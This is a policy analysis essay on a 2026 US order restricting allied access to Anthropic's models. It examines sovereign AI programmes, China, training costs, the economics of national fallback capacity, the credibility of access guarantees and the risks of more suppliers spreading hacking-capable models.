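While hosting the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that "we won't buy any models" if "overnight, you can just flip the switch", according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). But he was still seeking more access to American AI that day. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he led talks on giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models.

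The partners could be countries or companies, and Macron expected progress within weeks, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Supporters of the idea told The National that sharing innovations among partners would help keep China from catching up (*G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, also called for broad access to American models. The threat to leave was partly a way to bargain for access.

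Three days later Macron urged Europeans to prefer European technology and support open-source software (Lellouche, 2026, *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*). News of a French investment came the same week, but the investment probably wasn't a reaction to the shutdown, since investments usually take longer than eight days to arrange.

French politicians on both the far right and the far left wanted less dependence on the United States. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for Mistral, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of a digital colony of the United States. The European Commission said the episode proved that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. But the Commission had already planned for more sovereignty before the episode, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, notes that European governments disagreed about how much to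 spend on reducing their dependence.

### National programmes and when they began

Woodward and Rogoyski describe most of the large programmes outside the United States and China. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds details from the think tank's index of government-backed projects.

| Place | Main commitments | Began or announced | Remaining dependence |
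|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion and build four or five very large data centres | February 2025 | Imported chips, expensive electricity |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion for public computing; £500 million to back domestic firms | 2025; April 2026 | American frontier models |
| Japan | Domestic models and computing as a fallback | Before June 2026 | Global supply chains |
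| South Korea | State-backed models trained from scratch | 2025 | Nvidia chips |
| India | 11 projects, including models in Indian languages | Mostly before June 2026 | Foreign chips and capital |
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion of AI investment at home and abroad | Since early 2024 | American chips, export conditions and limits on work with China |
| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion planned for the state company HUMAIN | 2025 | American rules on technology |

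Every programme in the table was under way before the order. Britain published another plan in June 2026, worth £1.1 billion and including a £750 million supercomputer due in 2030. Officials are very unlikely to have designed it in the days after they lost access to Fable 5.

*Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) counts 51 new projects worldwide in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026. The surge came before the order and had slowed slightly. The count ends in June, less than three weeks after the models went offline, so it can't show how governments responded. Budgets take months to write, so any effect on public spending should appear in the figures for late 2026 and 2027.

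Fear of losing access was already one reason countries built their own models. CNAS, a US think tank, reports that this fear is leading more of them to train models from scratch instead of building on foreign ones. The effect of limiting access is hard to isolate because countries also have other motives. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists soft power as one, and many governments want models that work well in their own languages.

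Announcements also overstate what countries can do. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that many of these efforts lack clear funding and technical expertise. In the CNAS index, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, and the total includes both statements of intent and money already spent.

### China

China's government set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030. American limits on chips and the AI companies' own bans on Chinese customers also predated the June order. A Chinese company deciding in July 2026 whether to train a larger model already had several strong reasons to do so, and the order added very little to them.

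The numbers don't help separate these causes. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) leaves out the United States and China. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after the order but built it from a base model it already had.

Chip controls also work differently from access limits. Cody concedes that restrictions on chipmaking equipment have slowed China, because chips are physical and come from a few manufacturers. These restrictions give Chinese companies a reason to catch up but also make catching up harder. Refusing API access gives them the same reason but makes it harder only to copy existing models.

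I think a new American access law would hardly change China's ambitions, because China is already trying about as hard as it can to build its own models. Premise 6 therefore probably holds for China, the country that matters most to its supporters. The law could still help Chinese companies win customers in other countries. The Stimson Center warns that countries worried about being cut off by the US may turn to Chinese AI. According to CNAS, Chinese models were largely absent from national projects before 2025 but had reached six countries by mid-2026. This trend also began before the order.

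### What a frontier model costs

Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of chips and energy for a leading model's final training run has multiplied by 3.5 each year since 2020. They expect a single model to cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs another $3 billion to $5 billion and uses as much electricity as a small city. Few researchers know how to use one, and most of them work for the leading companies.

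Better methods halve the computing needed to reach a given level of ability about every eight months, which makes reaching it cheaper. Suppose today's best model cost $1 billion to train, and a country can afford $200 million. The cost has to fall to a fifth, which takes 2.3 halvings, or about 19 months. A country with only $50 million would have to wait almost three years. Cheaper chips would shorten both waits, but a shortage of experienced staff would lengthen them.

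Open-weight models have recently matched the hacking ability of the best closed models about four to seven months later. A country that spent $200 million training its own model would therefore wait much longer for equivalent ability than one that downloaded an open-weight model.

A group led by SK Telecom trained South Korea's A.X K1 from scratch on a moderate budget. Training used up to 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days, which is at most 2.7 million chip-hours, or roughly $8 million at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. The run took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, by the standard estimate of six operations per active weight for each token. The threshold in the United States government's abandoned 2025 rule on model weights was 50 times that number.

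CNAS finds that all the national models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights. Some are useful anyway. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, Switzerland's national model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted version did this better than one of Meta's models.

More than three-fifths of these projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. A country that builds its own data centre to avoid American cloud companies usually depends on American chips instead.

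### Running models and training them

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that most countries can secure the ability to run capable models but not to train frontier ones. Nationally controlled computers running open-weight or licensed models would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language costs a few million, and a staff able to test and operate such systems costs tens of millions a year.

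One recommendation is that countries keep their own copies of open-weight models, because a download site can close just as an API can. In July 2026, groups of technology companies objected after reports that the United States was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. China could also stop publishing them. Countries would still need enough hardware to run the copies they keep. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for its Kimi K3 model.

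Chatham House, a British think tank, thinks countries are much better off depending on foreign open models than on foreign closed ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) favours "managed interdependence", in which a country controls some layers of the technology and accepts foreign suppliers for others.

Mistral Large 4 is the best evidence that Woodward and Rogoyski are too pessimistic. Netzwoche's *Mistrals neues KI-Modell ist riesig, glänzt in Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, according to Mistral, the model ranks among the five best available models on one cyber index and completed 18 of 19 timed hacking tasks within 40 minutes. If Mistral's account is accurate, a European company has trained a model that many defenders would want.

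These results probably make Mistral's Large 4 look closer to the frontier than it is. Mistral itself notes that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards keep it from attempting some security tasks that Large 4 does not refuse, so a ranking of the publicly available versions partly measures how often they refuse. Short timed tasks also reveal little about whether a model could take over a large network. Most countries have no company like Mistral, which raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 from investors led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML.

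I think a stronger objection is that Woodward and Rogoyski consider only running a model or training one. A country can also download a good model and train it further, much as Z.ai did with its own base model to produce GLM-5.3. With a few dozen specialists and some practice networks, another country could turn GLM-5.3's published weights into a useful security model for far less than $1 billion, though it wouldn't reach the frontier.

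Their conclusion still holds for frontier training, but the ability to build dangerous models may spread more widely than it suggests.

### When a fallback is worth the money

Suppose a government pays $200 million a year for computers, stored weights and staff, and this fallback would avert half the loss if a foreign provider cut the country off. Let *p* be the chance of a cut-off in a given year and *L* the loss it would cause without a fallback. The fallback pays if

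0.5 × *p* × *L* > $200 million

If the yearly chance of a cut-off is 10 per cent, the loss from it has to exceed $4 billion to justify the expense, and if the chance is 2 per cent, $20 billion. If a cut-off cost the country $100 million a day, it would have to last more than 40 days at the higher probability and more than 200 at the lower. The June withdrawal lasted 18 days, so a repeat would cost $1.8 billion at that rate, too little to justify the expense at either probability.

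If government offices used a fallback every day in place of services worth $100 million a year, its net cost would halve, and so would both thresholds. Countries could also share a fallback. If ten countries split the bill equally and each still averted half its loss, each would break even with a loss of only $400 million at a 10 per cent chance. But a shared fallback might run short of capacity if all ten lost access at once.

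A national frontier programme has to meet a much higher standard. Assume it costs $3 billion a year and averts nine-tenths of the loss:

| Option | Loss needed at a 10% yearly chance | Loss needed at a 2% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback for $200 million | $4 billion | $20 billion |
| Frontier programme for $3 billion | $33 billion | $167 billion |
| Upgrading from the fallback to the frontier programme | $70 billion | $350 billion |

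In the last row, the extra $2.8 billion a year averts an extra 40 per cent of the loss, so it is worth spending only if the expected loss exceeds $7 billion a year. Few countries could expect to lose that much from a temporary cut-off. A government might still pay for a frontier programme to gain an industry, military secrecy or prestige, but protection against cut-offs alone doesn't justify the cost.

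### Guarantees, and why allies may doubt them

A country with stronger guarantees of access has less reason to build its own models. The chance that a particular ally loses access to a leading model in a given year, *p*, is the chance that Washington withdraws one multiplied by the chance that the withdrawal covers that ally. If these are 20 and 50 per cent, *p* is 10 per cent. If exempting allies cuts the second figure to 10 per cent, *p* falls to 2 per cent, and the loss needed to justify a $200 million fallback rises from $4 billion to $20 billion.

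Published criteria that required both a high hacking score and a severe, unpatched jailbreak would prevent withdrawals over minor jailbreaks, so the first figure would fall too. Publishing them would also mean allies could see a limit coming as models approached the threshold and move important work in time, which would reduce *L*. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend advance consultation and remedies, like those governments negotiate for energy and weapons supplies.

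The promise reduces allies' incentive to build their own models only if they believe it. If an ally thinks there is an even chance that Washington would keep its word, its estimate of *p* is 6 per cent, halfway between 2 and 10. A fallback is then worth its cost once the loss exceeds about $6.7 billion, so most of the incentive to build remains.

Allies have reasons to doubt that they can rely on access to American models. The administration refused Britain's request for an exemption in June 2026, and Lutnick kept the right to change his list of approved organisations at any time. The 2025 rule on model weights favoured eighteen partner countries, but the next administration abandoned it after four months. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, concludes that access to American AI is now a foreign-policy tool that Washington can use unilaterally.

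Woodward and Rogoyski think the credibility problem is worse for AI than it was for GPS, because the models belong to private companies. These companies have obligations to shareholders and creditors, and some could run out of money. An American president can't promise that Anthropic will still be selling a particular model in five years.

Guarantees of continued access are most convincing when they are difficult to break. The United States gave one for GPS when it ordered satellites that could not degrade the civilian signal. The closest equivalent for AI would be to keep a copy of the model's weights in an allied government's own data centre. Washington couldn't switch that copy off, but spies would have another place to steal the weights from. A simpler option is a treaty that requires, say, 90 days' notice before access is cut off, except in a defined emergency. A treaty would be easier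 to break, but a government that broke it would damage its diplomatic relations.

### Whether the June order was aimed at Europe

In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disputes the popular European account of the order. He argues that officials wanted the models offline for everyone, including Americans, as Lutnick's reported remark to Amodei also suggests. The officials used export law, which distinguishes between Americans and foreigners, because they had no obvious power to order a domestic recall.

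He considers the alternatives. The Defense Production Act is mainly for directing companies to produce things. To use emergency economic powers, the president would have had to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. No agency can recall AI software the way regulators can recall a drug.

The evidence fits this explanation well. The US government asked Europe for nothing in return for access, so the order was also a poor example of the coercion Farrell and Newman describe.

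However, Galileo suggests that allies respond to what a government can do as well as to what it intends. European hospitals would lose a model just as quickly through a badly chosen law as through a hostile decision. One remedy would be for Congress to create a power to suspend a dangerous model for everyone, which would give officials less reason to use a rule about foreigners the next time. European users would still lose access during a suspension, but they would know that American users had lost it too.

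Christakis also rejects the claim that Europe is better off without these models, because refusing them on principle would weaken its defences while it was still building alternatives.

### More suppliers and more sources of danger

Work that depends on AI is harder to disrupt when there are more good models. If a bank in Frankfurt can switch from Claude to Mistral within a day, it can keep working, with somewhat lower quality, when an American order, a bankruptcy or a technical failure cuts off its access to Claude. In July 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, Mistral and other companies argued in a joint statement that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect.

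Each new supplier may also give attackers another dangerous model. Large 4's willingness to do security work helps defenders, as Mistral says, but an extortionist in Florida has also been able to download the model since 29 October. Excluding France, which would be on almost any American list of trusted allies, could therefore encourage the spread of the hacking ability that the limit was meant to contain.

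American companies and agencies would also lose some influence over safety. When a customer moves to a model on its own servers, the American provider's filters and monitoring no longer apply. If many customers leave, American testing bodies will have early access to a smaller share of the models in use, and the revenue those customers take with them may help fund competitors with weaker safeguards. Some influence over safety would remain, since European companies still have to follow EU rules, and Moonshot let the British and American institutes test Kimi K3 before it published the weights.

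The earlier calculation counted the damage from a rival programme, *R*, only once, but that damage could recur, so *R* might have to be large. As a rough example, suppose a limit averts 30 per cent of the monthly harm for six months, which equals the harm attackers would do in 1.8 months of open access. Suppose also that exclusion creates a new developer, which publishes one dangerous model a year, each a month earlier than anyone else would have. Attackers then get an extra month with each model. If a month's harm stays the same, the new developer cancels the whole benefit in less than two years.

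The countries most likely to respond to a limit by building their own models are those that have the money and skill to build strong ones but would otherwise have bought American ones, such as France, Japan and South Korea. China had been building its own for years, and most poorer countries can't afford to. CNAS concludes that Washington should make access more predictable and help its partners build with American technology, since no country will accept complete dependence. For a country limit, that means exempting close allies and telling them so before a model crosses the threshold.
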